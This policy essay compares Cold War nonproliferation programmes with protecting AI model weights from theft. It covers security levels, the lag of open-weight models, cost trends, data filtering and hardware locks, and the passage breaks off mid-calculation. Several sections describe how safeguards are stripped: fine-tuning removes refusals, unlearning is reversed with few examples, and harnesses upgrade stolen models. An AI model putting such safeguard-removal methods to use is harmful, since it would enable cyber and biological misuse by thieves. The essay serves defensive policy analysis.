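In Kazakhstan, the Americans removed the material instead of guarding it. According to the National Security Archive's *Nunn-Lugar Revisited* (2014), a factory near Ust-Kamenogorsk held more than half a tonne of highly enriched uranium left over from a Soviet submarine project. The Kazakh government wanted the uranium gone and agreed to sell it.

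In October 1994, three C-5 transport aircraft flew an American team and its equipment to Kazakhstan for Project Sapphire. The team had to repackage the uranium, which was in metal chunks, pellets, fuel rods and contaminated graphite, according to DTRA's *After Action report*. In November the Americans moved 581 kilograms to the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, with Russia's full knowledge, according to NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*. The Hiroshima bomb used about 64 kilograms of uranium, so this was enough for about nine or ten bombs of that type. Frontline's *Project Sapphire* gives the figure as 25, which is too high for that type, though a more efficient design could have made 25 bombs possible.

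The United States made a much larger purchase from Russia under a 1993 agreement. Russia diluted 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled warheads, enough for 20,000 warheads at 25 kilograms each, and sold it as fuel for American power stations. The last shipment arrived in December 2013, and Russia earned roughly $17 billion over the two decades. The deal outlasted several political crises, probably because both sides benefited commercially.

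Buying back a model file is pointless because the seller can keep a copy. Both uranium purchases avoided this problem. Kazakhstan no longer had the uranium it sold, and nobody can use diluted uranium in a bomb without enriching it again. Model weights have no equivalent of dilution. The nearest equivalent of Sapphire would be moving weights off a badly protected server and wiping the disks, which works only if nobody has copied them yet.

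### Paying the scientists

Many weapons scientists had seen their salaries collapse, and they could take their knowledge abroad. In the early 1990s the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid these scientists for civilian research. The centre also arranged collaborations with Western organisations and helped to commercialise discoveries, as Hollon describes in *From Russia, with Labs*.

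The best evidence on whether the pay mattered comes from a 2003 survey of 602 Russian scientists with relevant skills. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber) reports that about a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and that scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. This is encouraging, but funders did not award grants at random, and scientists with Western colleagues may have been both more likely to win one and less willing to work in those countries. The survey also measured only whether scientists said they would consider such jobs, not whether they took them.

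Few scientists seem to have gone. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, writes that few had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. If most of those who lost their scientific careers did not sell secrets, the grants can have prevented only a few sales. Preventing even one sale of sufficiently dangerous knowledge could still have justified the cost.

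The grants also reached many of the wrong people. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined a similar programme run by the Energy Department and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists on the projects it checked had claimed no weapons experience. Some institutes used the money to recruit younger scientists, which may have sustained weapons laboratories that would otherwise have shrunk.

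### Destroying missiles before looters arrive

The United States also pays other governments to destroy surplus MANPADS and secure the rest. By 2011 the State Department had counted more than 32,500 destroyed in over 30 countries since 2003. That is more than six times the number its teams secured in Libya after the depots had been looted, and at least four times the GAO's 2004 estimate of missiles outside government control worldwide. Many of the destroyed missiles would never have gone missing, so the comparison overstates the programme's effect. Even so, destroying a missile in a government depot is far easier than finding it after it has gone missing.

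Owners can decide to stop destroying their stockpiles partway through. Nicaragua destroyed about 1,000 of its roughly 2,000 missiles in 2004, then stopped because its legislature objected, and a later president offered to trade some of the remainder for medical equipment. For missiles that a government keeps, the usual advice is to store the gripstocks separately, so that a thief has to break into two places. AI developers can similarly keep encrypted weights and the key on different systems.

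### Did thefts fall?

Known thefts of weapons-usable nuclear material from the former Soviet Union are few, and most date from the 1990s, but many thefts may never have been discovered. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at an institute near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, a few dozen grams at a time. Each theft was small enough to fall within the losses the institute's accounts allowed for. Police caught him by chance because he was with neighbours they were arresting for stealing batteries.

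Suppose ten thefts happen each year and two become known. A programme that halved theft would reduce the expected number of known cases from two to one. But even without the programme, about 40% of years would have one known case or none. Better inventories also make the count harder to interpret, because they reveal thefts that the old paper records would have missed.

There is no good comparison group either. American teams could not choose sites at random, and Russia kept them out of many of the most sensitive ones. The Russian economy also recovered from 1999, so guards were being paid again while the new fences went up. The end of cooperation in 2014 is a poor test because Russia disclosed less afterwards, so the absence of reported thefts since then is weak evidence that none occurred.

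Auditors could at least check whether the equipment existed and whether anyone used it. In 2001 the GAO found that the Energy Department had installed complete or partial security systems for 192 of 603 tonnes of vulnerable material. GAO staff found a gate open and unattended at one site, and guards at another ignored a metal detector when it went off. In 2007 the GAO reported considerable progress but doubted that Russia would maintain the equipment without American money. The Pentagon's own inspectors found that a plant built for about $95 million to dispose of rocket fuel stood idle because Russia had used the fuel for space launches. Matthew Bunn's *Securing the Bomb* reports from Harvard credited the programme with major improvements but warned repeatedly about insiders and poor upkeep.

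The programme probably reduced theft, because early security was so poor that even basic measures such as bricking up windows must have prevented some. The case for removing or destroying uranium is much stronger than the case for guarding it better, because removal and destruction leave no uranium at the site to steal.

### Security levels for model weights

AI security can be measured against a more detailed scale than the nuclear programme had in 1991. In 2024 RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights and set out five security levels. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out.

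| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
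| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except in production use; eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed about the rest. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously slow the best state hackers. Some considered the limits on outgoing data extremely useful, but others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

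Leading developers appear to be around the middle of this scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts them at roughly SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Neither estimate is based on published audits.

### Who needs the help?

Suppose ten developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 65%. Making one developer perfectly secure lowers this only to 61%, while halving the risk at all ten lowers it to 40%. Real thieves look for the easiest target, which makes securing the weakest developers even more important. Spending everything on securing the market leader is therefore a mistake if other developers' models are nearly as dangerous.

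Companies that hold someone else's model, as Fireworks AI did for its customers, are also weak points. One of the leaks RAND counts involved the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Much of the remedy for such companies is routine. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights, keeping them off local devices and restricting access by role. A host could also adopt confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, although in 2024 RAND's experts considered it promising but not ready for production.

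American policy has begun to move towards this kind of help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include staff vetting, tests of defences, improvements to data centre security and research that companies cannot do alone. The memorandum has no budget of its own, and companies can decline the help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, which is more like Nunn and Lugar's programme.

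A government could instead require better security, but RAND warns in its work on governance that overly strict rules could shut out small firms. This is a reason to subsidize security at the firms least able to afford it.

### Sharing warnings with rivals

Information about attackers costs less to share than guards or hardware. If one developer recognises a thief's method and shares it, the others can block it before the thief targets them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been exchanging information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In August, an alliance led by Nvidia announced plans for its own exchange, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026).

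Competition law can discourage developers from helping each other with security, because rivals that coordinate can be accused of forming a cartel. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill to reduce that risk, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July. It would let companies exchange security information and assistance, including staff and hardware, so a large developer could lend engineers to a small one. Companies could also agree to delay a dangerous model if they first notified the Justice Department. The exemption would not cover price-fixing, and a company sued over its cooperation would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for security alone. Because of that burden of proof, cautious lawyers may still advise companies not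 to cooperate.

Governments hold some of the most useful information and classify much of it. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June as a "pickup game" in which officials and companies made up the rules as they went. Hersman expects biological threats to be harder to handle than cyber ones because there is no established channel for sharing information about them.

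### After one model is gone

Better security cannot bring back a stolen file or stop another company from independently building an equal model. RAND also sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that anyone can download. This limits what outside help could do for Chinese laboratories, since most of their known frontier models are open-weight, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

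Helping a developer improve its security after a theft can still protect its next model, which is likely to be more dangerous than the one that escaped. A thief who got in once knows the developer's systems and has reason to return. The developer is also easier to persuade at this stage, and may welcome outside inspectors it previously refused.

Training methods need protection too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learned two years' worth of improvements could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power.

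Methods are harder to guard than weights because an employee can pass on an idea in conversation, while a terabyte file has to leave through a network or on a drive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend splitting knowledge between teams so that few people understand the whole, and they warn that the strictest levels of protection would interfere with daily research even more than guarding weights does. The Russian science centres' grants are a closer precedent here than the fences, but AI researchers are not short of money, and a grant would not keep many of them at home.

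### Strengthening a competitor

Helping a rival guard its models has drawbacks for the helper. The rival can spend the money it saves on better AI, just as critics of Nunn and Lugar's programme complained that it freed Russia to spend more on weapons. The helper's security engineers may also reveal how their own systems work. And security that keeps thieves out of a laboratory also keeps out foreign intelligence services, which might otherwise have noticed that the laboratory was building something dangerous.

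American officials accepted some of these drawbacks during the Cold War. In 1962 they publicly described electronic locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without a code, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt them. The locks don't make a bomb more powerful, and an unauthorised Soviet launch would have hurt Americans too. The same reasoning applies to helping a Chinese laboratory secure a model that a criminal gang might steal and use against American hospitals.

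The case for helping is weaker when the model's owner is the main threat. It also depends on what the helper shares. A published standard such as RAND's gives a rival very little it couldn't get anyway, while engineers working side by side may transfer knowledge that improves the rival's models. But difficult security work may require that kind of contact. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) studies such cooperation between nuclear rivals. In Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding argues that robust technical cooperation is "crucial to building the trust" scientists need to pass on unwritten know-how.

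China is the difficult case for AI, and the record of nuclear cooperation with it is mixed. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes decades of cooperation in which China was eager to learn. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed the official work, according to the American nuclear security organisation NTI (2026), but NTI still brought experts from both countries to the centre in July 2026. An exchange on AI security could also start unofficially, covering published standards and methods for detecting thieves but not training methods.

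## How long does an escaped capability stay dangerous?

If nobody can get an escaped capability back, governments may have to wait until it stops being useful. Missiles eventually stop working, though not on a predictable date. Secret software exploits stop working once users install a fix for the flaw. An AI model keeps working indefinitely, so waiting helps only if newer models overtake it or its targets become harder to hurt.

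### How missiles age

A shoulder-fired missile needs a working battery and rocket motor. The Stinger and many other types also need gas to cool the seeker, the heat sensor that guides the missile. The battery is chemically inactive until the operator sets off a small charge that melts its contents. A Stinger then has 45 seconds of power, according to the Small Arms Survey's *MANPADS Proliferation Reduction by Design* (2015). The cooling gas comes in the same replaceable unit as the battery.

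Published estimates of how long these missiles last differ. StrategyPage (2002), a military news site, says the Stinger's battery unit lasts a few years and its rocket motor 15, after which the motor becomes erratic. The Small Arms Survey says batteries of this type can remain usable for decades. The gas in the battery unit may explain part of the difference, since it has a shorter shelf life than the battery chemistry. Storage matters too, and a missile kept in a sealed case in a dry bunker presumably outlasts one that guerrillas have carried over mountains.

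The motors in the Stingers that the CIA sent to Afghanistan from 1986 began to reach the end of their stated life in 2001. That year, the Taliban fired some of the missiles at American aircraft and missed. In 2005, two specialists from the Jane's defence publications told RFE/RL that most of the remaining Stingers were probably too old to rely on. One of the specialists thought that most terrorist groups would have switched to SA-7s by then.

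The SA-7's seeker needs no cooling gas, so the missile has one less part that can expire. Many black-market SA-7s failed, according to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2011), but plenty still had good batteries. Fighters in Iraq had fired several in the previous six years without shooting anything down.

Owners can also repair old missiles. In 2014 the United States was refurbishing 2,005 Stingers with new rocket motors and electronics to last another ten years. This cost about $5,500 per missile, compared with about $40,000 for a new one, according to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2014). Guerrillas can't do this work, and substitute batteries are hard to build because manufacturers tailor each battery to its weapon, according to the blog Military Analysis (2022). But militants have run old missiles from improvised external power supplies. In Gaza, fighters appear to have fitted modern gripstocks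 to Cold War SA-7 tubes, according to TWZ's *Illicit Trade Of Chinese Shoulder-Fired Surface-To-Air Missiles Increasing*.

Age therefore reduces the number of loose missiles that work, but governments can't set a date after which the danger is over. The Small Arms Survey's *Big Issue, Big Problem?* (2004) found it difficult to determine how many no longer worked. Even if most old missiles fail, a group with several may still have one that works. If each has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, a cache of ten has an 89% chance of containing at least one that does.

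### Secret flaws in software

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so has had no days to fix. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, is the best-known measurement of how long such flaws last. They obtained data on more than 200 flaws, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a group that searched for them. About 40% were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017).

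The zero-day flaws RAND studied lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter survived for less than 1.51 years and another quarter for more than 9.5, as SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reported. A working exploit took a median of 22 days to write and could give a hacker years of access.

G5 Cyber Security's *Zero-Day Facts of Life Revealed in RAND Study* reports that after one year, other people had found only 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile. If that rate were constant and flaws disappeared for no other reason, they would last about 17 years on average, much longer than 6.9 years. Some probably disappeared for other reasons, such as programmers rewriting the faulty code without noticing the flaw.

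Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the sample was small and possibly unusual. The study also measured how often flaws became public, but a government that keeps an exploit secret would rather know how often a rival intelligence service has secretly found the same flaw, and that rate may be very different.

The RAND figures also come from a time when finding a serious flaw took scarce human experts. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that defenders with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 model had found 2,436 in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Both companies were describing their own products,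 but the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities has also risen. The July edition of *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported a spike in disclosures after Mythos Preview. In October, Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) described the rise as exponential.

A secret stockpile of exploits probably loses value faster now than it did in 2017, partly because different AI models searching the same code are likely to find many of the same flaws. Anthropic reported this overlap when it tested weaker models on the flaws that led to Fable 5's suspension. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, 89 out of 100 secret flaws would still be unknown to others after two years. If AI raised the rate to 40%, an illustrative figure, 36 would be.

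A flaw stays dangerous after it is discovered because users who haven't installed the fix remain exposed. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that a published fix can also show an attacker where the flaw is.

### Absolute and added danger

A stolen model differs from a stolen exploit because its holder can use it to look for new flaws, including flaws in software written after the theft.

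A stolen model loses its advantage as other models catch up, though the file itself keeps working. Suppose a gang can break into ten companies a month with a stolen model, and could break into four with the best model anyone can download. The absolute danger from this gang is ten break-ins a month, of which the theft added six. If someone then publishes an equally good model, the added danger falls to zero, because the gang could do the same without the stolen file. But the gang still breaks into ten companies a month, and every other gang can now do so too.

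A government's priorities should therefore change over time. Recovering the stolen copy is most useful at the beginning and almost useless once an equally capable model is available for download. Protecting the companies matters throughout, and becomes more urgent at that point.

### How far behind are downloadable models?

The added danger from a theft lasts roughly until open-weight models catch up. Several groups have measured this lag by finding an earlier closed model with about the same test score as a leading open-weight one.

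In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires a model to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

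CAISI, an American government centre, reached a similar result with other tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) put the lag of open-weight models at 6 to 7 months in October, based on an Epoch AI index that combines many cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

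*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the general ability of open-weight and closed models using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, that day's best open-weight model was 93 days behind, counting from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score.

These figures differ partly because they use different end dates for the lag. AISI counts up to the open-weight model's release, while Epoch and Raschka, in their headline figures, count up to the day of the comparison. A lag counted the second way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The table gives both counts where the dates allow.

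| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar score | Lag at release | Lag at later comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | – |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months | – |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Epoch, cyber index | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | About 4–5 months | 6–7 months |
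| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Raschka, general index | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |

The lag at release is the better guide to how long a thief stays ahead. The lag in hacking ability is about four to seven months by these measures, and it is unclear whether it is still shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

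An average lag can also mislead when the stolen model was a big improvement on everything before it. Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's cyber index in April 2026. The best open-weight model scored 160 in mid-October, according to Mantell and Stewart. On that measure, someone who stole Mythos Preview in April would still have had a small advantage six months later. But Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, describe GLM-5.3 as having similar abilities, so the length of the lag depends on how close a match has to be.

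The lag depends heavily on a few Chinese companies choosing to publish their weights. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing, fewer people would have dangerous models, but a thief with a stolen model would stay ahead longer.

### Stolen on release day, or six months before

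Suppose a developer releases a closed model on 1 July and an equally capable open-weight model appears five months later, on 1 December. Someone who steals the weights on release day has an advantage over users of downloadable models for five months. Someone who stole the finished weights on 1 January has it for eleven. In general,

months of advantage = months between theft and release + open-weight lag.

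A theft on or after 1 December adds nothing, at least once the open-weight model's users have removed its safeguards.

| Open-weight lag | Stolen on release day | Stolen six months before release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (about the lag at release on Raschka's general index) | 2 months | 8 months |
| 4 months (AISI's lower figure for hacking) | 4 months | 10 months |
| 7 months (AISI's higher figure for hacking) | 7 months | 13 months |

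The early theft gives the thief a little under twice as much time as the theft on release day if the lag is seven months, and four times as much if the lag is two months. If open-weight developers keep catching up faster, a growing share of the added danger will come from thefts of unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a given score with private models before any public release, so a model could be stolen well before the public hears of it.

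The six months before release are also more dangerous than the six months after. From January to July in this example, the thief has the model and outside defenders don't. Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar, but a sufficiently early theft would have given the thief access first. After release, defenders can use the hosted model. Other attackers can too if they find ways around its safeguards, which reduces the thief's advantage from having a private copy.

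If the thief published the file, the advantage over other attackers would disappear, but the total harm would probably be much larger.

### The same ability gets cheaper

As a stolen model loses its lead, the ability it offers also gets cheaper for everyone. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They estimate that this cost falls by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

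None of the five tests measures hacking, but if hacking followed the same trend, an attack that needs $10,000 of computing today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two, and many more people could afford it. The decline slows over time, however. The cost of reaching a score falls about 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

AISI's results offer a rough check. On short hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was released five months later and cost $0.28. But Opus 4.6 cost only about two and a half times as much as GLM-5.2. These figures are based on developers' advertised prices, which include different profit margins. Someone running a downloaded or stolen model would instead pay to buy or rent hardware.

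The holder of a stolen model gets only part of this saving, because much of it comes from newer models that need less computing for the same result. Eventually, downloading one of those becomes cheaper than continuing to run the stolen model. The terrorist groups thought to have swapped their ageing Stingers for SA-7s would have made a similar choice, although their Stingers were failing with age and a stolen model doesn't wear out.

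### Better defences

How much harm an old model can do also depends on whether its targets have improved their defenses. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulates a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as someone who stole a model would.

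A company with defences like Zero Energy's would therefore have much less to fear from a stolen copy of GPT-5.6 Sol than from one of GPT-6 Astra. Improving its network could make an older stolen model nearly harmless to it. A hospital that kept its old, weakly defended network wouldn't get that protection.

Biological weapons are a harder case because vaccines take far longer to develop and distribute than software fixes. A model that gives real help with such weapons could stay dangerous for many years after other models overtake it. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other capabilities, so the hacking lag doesn't show how soon open-weight models will offer the same help.

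### Can an old model become more dangerous?

A stolen model can become more capable after the theft, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same weights. The discussion so far has not accounted for this. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model alone understates the risk, because an attacker uses it with other tools and with a harness, the software that lets the model run commands and keep track of a long task. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, but the technical point is sound.

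Small changes to a model's setup can affect its performance. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it scored 5–10% lower without a short set of formatting instructions that Z.ai had supplied. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If the problem was planning, a better harness might take the same model further.

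Long attacks are especially sensitive to such improvements. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps and cannot retry. It would finish the whole attack 3% of the time. If better tools raised the chance per step to 97%, it would finish 38% of the time. Real attackers can retry failed steps, so the difference would be smaller, but a model that looked harmless when it escaped could become useful to attackers later.

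A holder can also improve the stolen model by fine-tuning it on successful attacks, or use its answers to help train a successor. The refurbished Stingers received a new warhead that made them more effective against small drones, but that took a military programme. Somebody with a stolen model can upgrade it by downloading a new harness that a stranger wrote for a different model.

Better public tools make an old stolen model more dangerous, but they don't necessarily increase the danger it adds beyond that of open-weight models, since most of the tools work with those models too. The added danger grows if the tools improve the stolen model more than the open-weight ones, or if its holder develops better tools and keeps them private. An intelligence service with its own engineers is more likely to do that than a criminal gang. Even then, the holder has to improve the old model faster than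 other people publish new ones.

The original developer still has the same weights, so it can measure how much more capable the stolen model has become. Every few months, it could retest its own copy with the newest tools and fine-tuning methods, and compare it with the best open-weight model using the same tools. Test results from the day of release would gradually become less reliable for judging both how dangerous the model is and how much danger it adds beyond open-weight models.

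## Can a lost copy be made hard to use?

A stolen model does harm only when its holder runs it, and a holder with suitable hardware can run it for as long as it stays useful. A developer could try to prevent this by building a lock into the model before it is stolen, and a government could try to keep the holder from getting the chips needed to run it. Designers have also considered locks for shoulder-fired missiles, but most of those locks have not been built.

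### Locks for missiles

In its 2015 study of missile design, the Small Arms Survey looked at several ways to lock shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles (MANPADS). An operator might have to enter a code or attach an electronic key, which would activate the missile for a limited time. The battery could expire after a set date, or a satellite-navigation receiver could block any launch outside a permitted area. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their arms export controls, had already agreed to put launch controls into newly designed missiles once the technology was available, but the Survey found no missile that appeared to have secure launch controls.

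Location limits are poorly suited to how the missile works. A navigation receiver fresh out of storage can take 15 minutes to find its position, but the missile's battery lasts 30 to 90 seconds and Stinger crews train to fire within 10 seconds. Keeping the receiver on standby would require an extra battery that soldiers would have to check and recharge, but manufacturers design these missiles to stay in their cases for years with little maintenance.

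Expiry dates are easier, because a receiver can get the exact time from the satellites almost instantly and the missile could compare it with a stored "valid until" date. Manufacturers could also make batteries that fail on schedule, but militants already run old missiles from improvised power supplies, so the gripstock would have to recognise approved batteries electronically. Because armies order batteries long in advance, each one might need to last one to five years. Even so, a two-year limit with no way around it would have disabled the Stingers delivered to Afghanistan in 1986 and 1987 before the CIA began its buyback in 1990.

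The military objections may be harder to overcome than the engineering ones. Somebody has to issue, protect and renew the codes, and a crew under air attack can't wait for a new one. If the missile destroys itself after several wrong codes, a crew can lose it through an honest mistake, but if it survives, a thief can keep trying. Governments that import missiles may worry about who controls the lock. A thief may also steal the key along with the missile. The Wassenaar states added a condition that launch controls should not make the weapon less effective for its legal user, and an army that dislikes the controls can easily use that condition to refuse them.

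The Survey's most useful suggestion for AI is that the key should supply data the missile needs to hit anything, such as settings for its guidance system, because a technician can bypass a key that only sends a yes or no. Most AI safeguards resemble the yes-or-no key, because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights.

### Leaving the knowledge out

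A developer can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by removing it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A keyword search flagged every document with at least two terms linked to dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the team removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

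The researchers then gave each model a published multiple-choice test on topics close to biological weapons, which serve as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did badly on this test but as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. To imitate an attacker, the team fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps.

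This is a good result, but 300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the text used for the original training, and a state could afford to train on far more. The models were also small. The unfiltered one scored about 50% on the biology test, where guessing scores 25%, so filtering had limited knowledge to keep out. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

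A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody includes with a question, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both supplied such information and fine-tuned the model. The holder of a filtered model therefore has to find the information first, which is a real obstacle for a novice but a small one for a trained biologist with access to a library.

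How well filtering works also depends on how developers do it. Casper and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's open-weight models from August 2025 in which one version of filtering was ineffective. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science and poorly on general tendencies such as toxic language. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, because programmers need the same knowledge to find and fix flaws that attackers use to find them. It looks close to hopeless for automated AI research, because developers want that ability more than almost any other.

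A developer with customers in biology could train two models, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for vetted laboratories. The complete model would then run on fewer machines, which are easier to guard, and a thief who got only the public model would gain much less. But the developer would have to decide this before training began and pay for at least part of the training twice.

### Training that resists changes

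Other methods try to make a finished model hard to modify. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when it processes harmful material and stays the same otherwise. A related method disturbs the model's internal activity during training to push it towards harmful answers, and teaches it to behave well anyway.

So far, people can undo these changes easily. In a November 2025 update to their report, Bengio and colleagues say fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", the general name for attempts to remove knowledge from a trained model. The knowledge apparently stays in the weights in some form. Circuit breaking is more useful as an addition to filtering, because it offers some protection when a user supplies the dangerous information.

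Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to increase how much is needed. How much is enough depends on who holds the copy. Suppose the original training took 100,000 chips three months, and undoing the safeguard takes 1% of that computing, or 3,000 chip-months. A gang with 16 chips would need more than 15 years, while a state with 10,000 chips would need nine days. No current method comes near this level for a frontier model. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) give their lowest rating for technological readiness to models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes. They reserve that rating for ideas without a working prototype.

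Locks protect missiles better than models in one respect, because a thief who defeats the lock on one missile still has to defeat it on the next. A single capable holder of a model can remove its safeguard and publish the result, which gives everyone else an unlocked copy.

### Weights that run only on certain chips

The developer could also tie a model to particular hardware. The closest available method is to encrypt the weights and keep the key inside approved chips, which decrypt the weights only while running the model. The chip then holds something the model needs to run, like the missile key that supplies guidance data.

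But if a thief copies decrypted weights from a running machine, any suitable chip can run the model. A stronger design would make the model's calculations depend on some feature of the approved chips that a thief could neither copy nor simulate in software, so even decrypted weights would be useless on other hardware. Barnett and colleagues put hardware-specific models in the same lowest category of readiness.

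Developers would also have practical objections, much like the armies'. They replace broken chips, rent extra capacity from several cloud companies and move models to newer hardware as it arrives. Each change would need new authorisation, and a fault in the system that issues it could shut down a service with millions of users.

### What it takes to run a stolen model

Without a lock in the model, the remaining obstacle is hardware. To run at a useful speed, a model's weights generally have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Many AI chips, including most versions of Nvidia's H100, have 80 gigabytes each. For a model of 1 terabyte, the size that Barnett gives for the top open-weight models,

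1,000 GB ÷ 80 GB per chip = 12.5,

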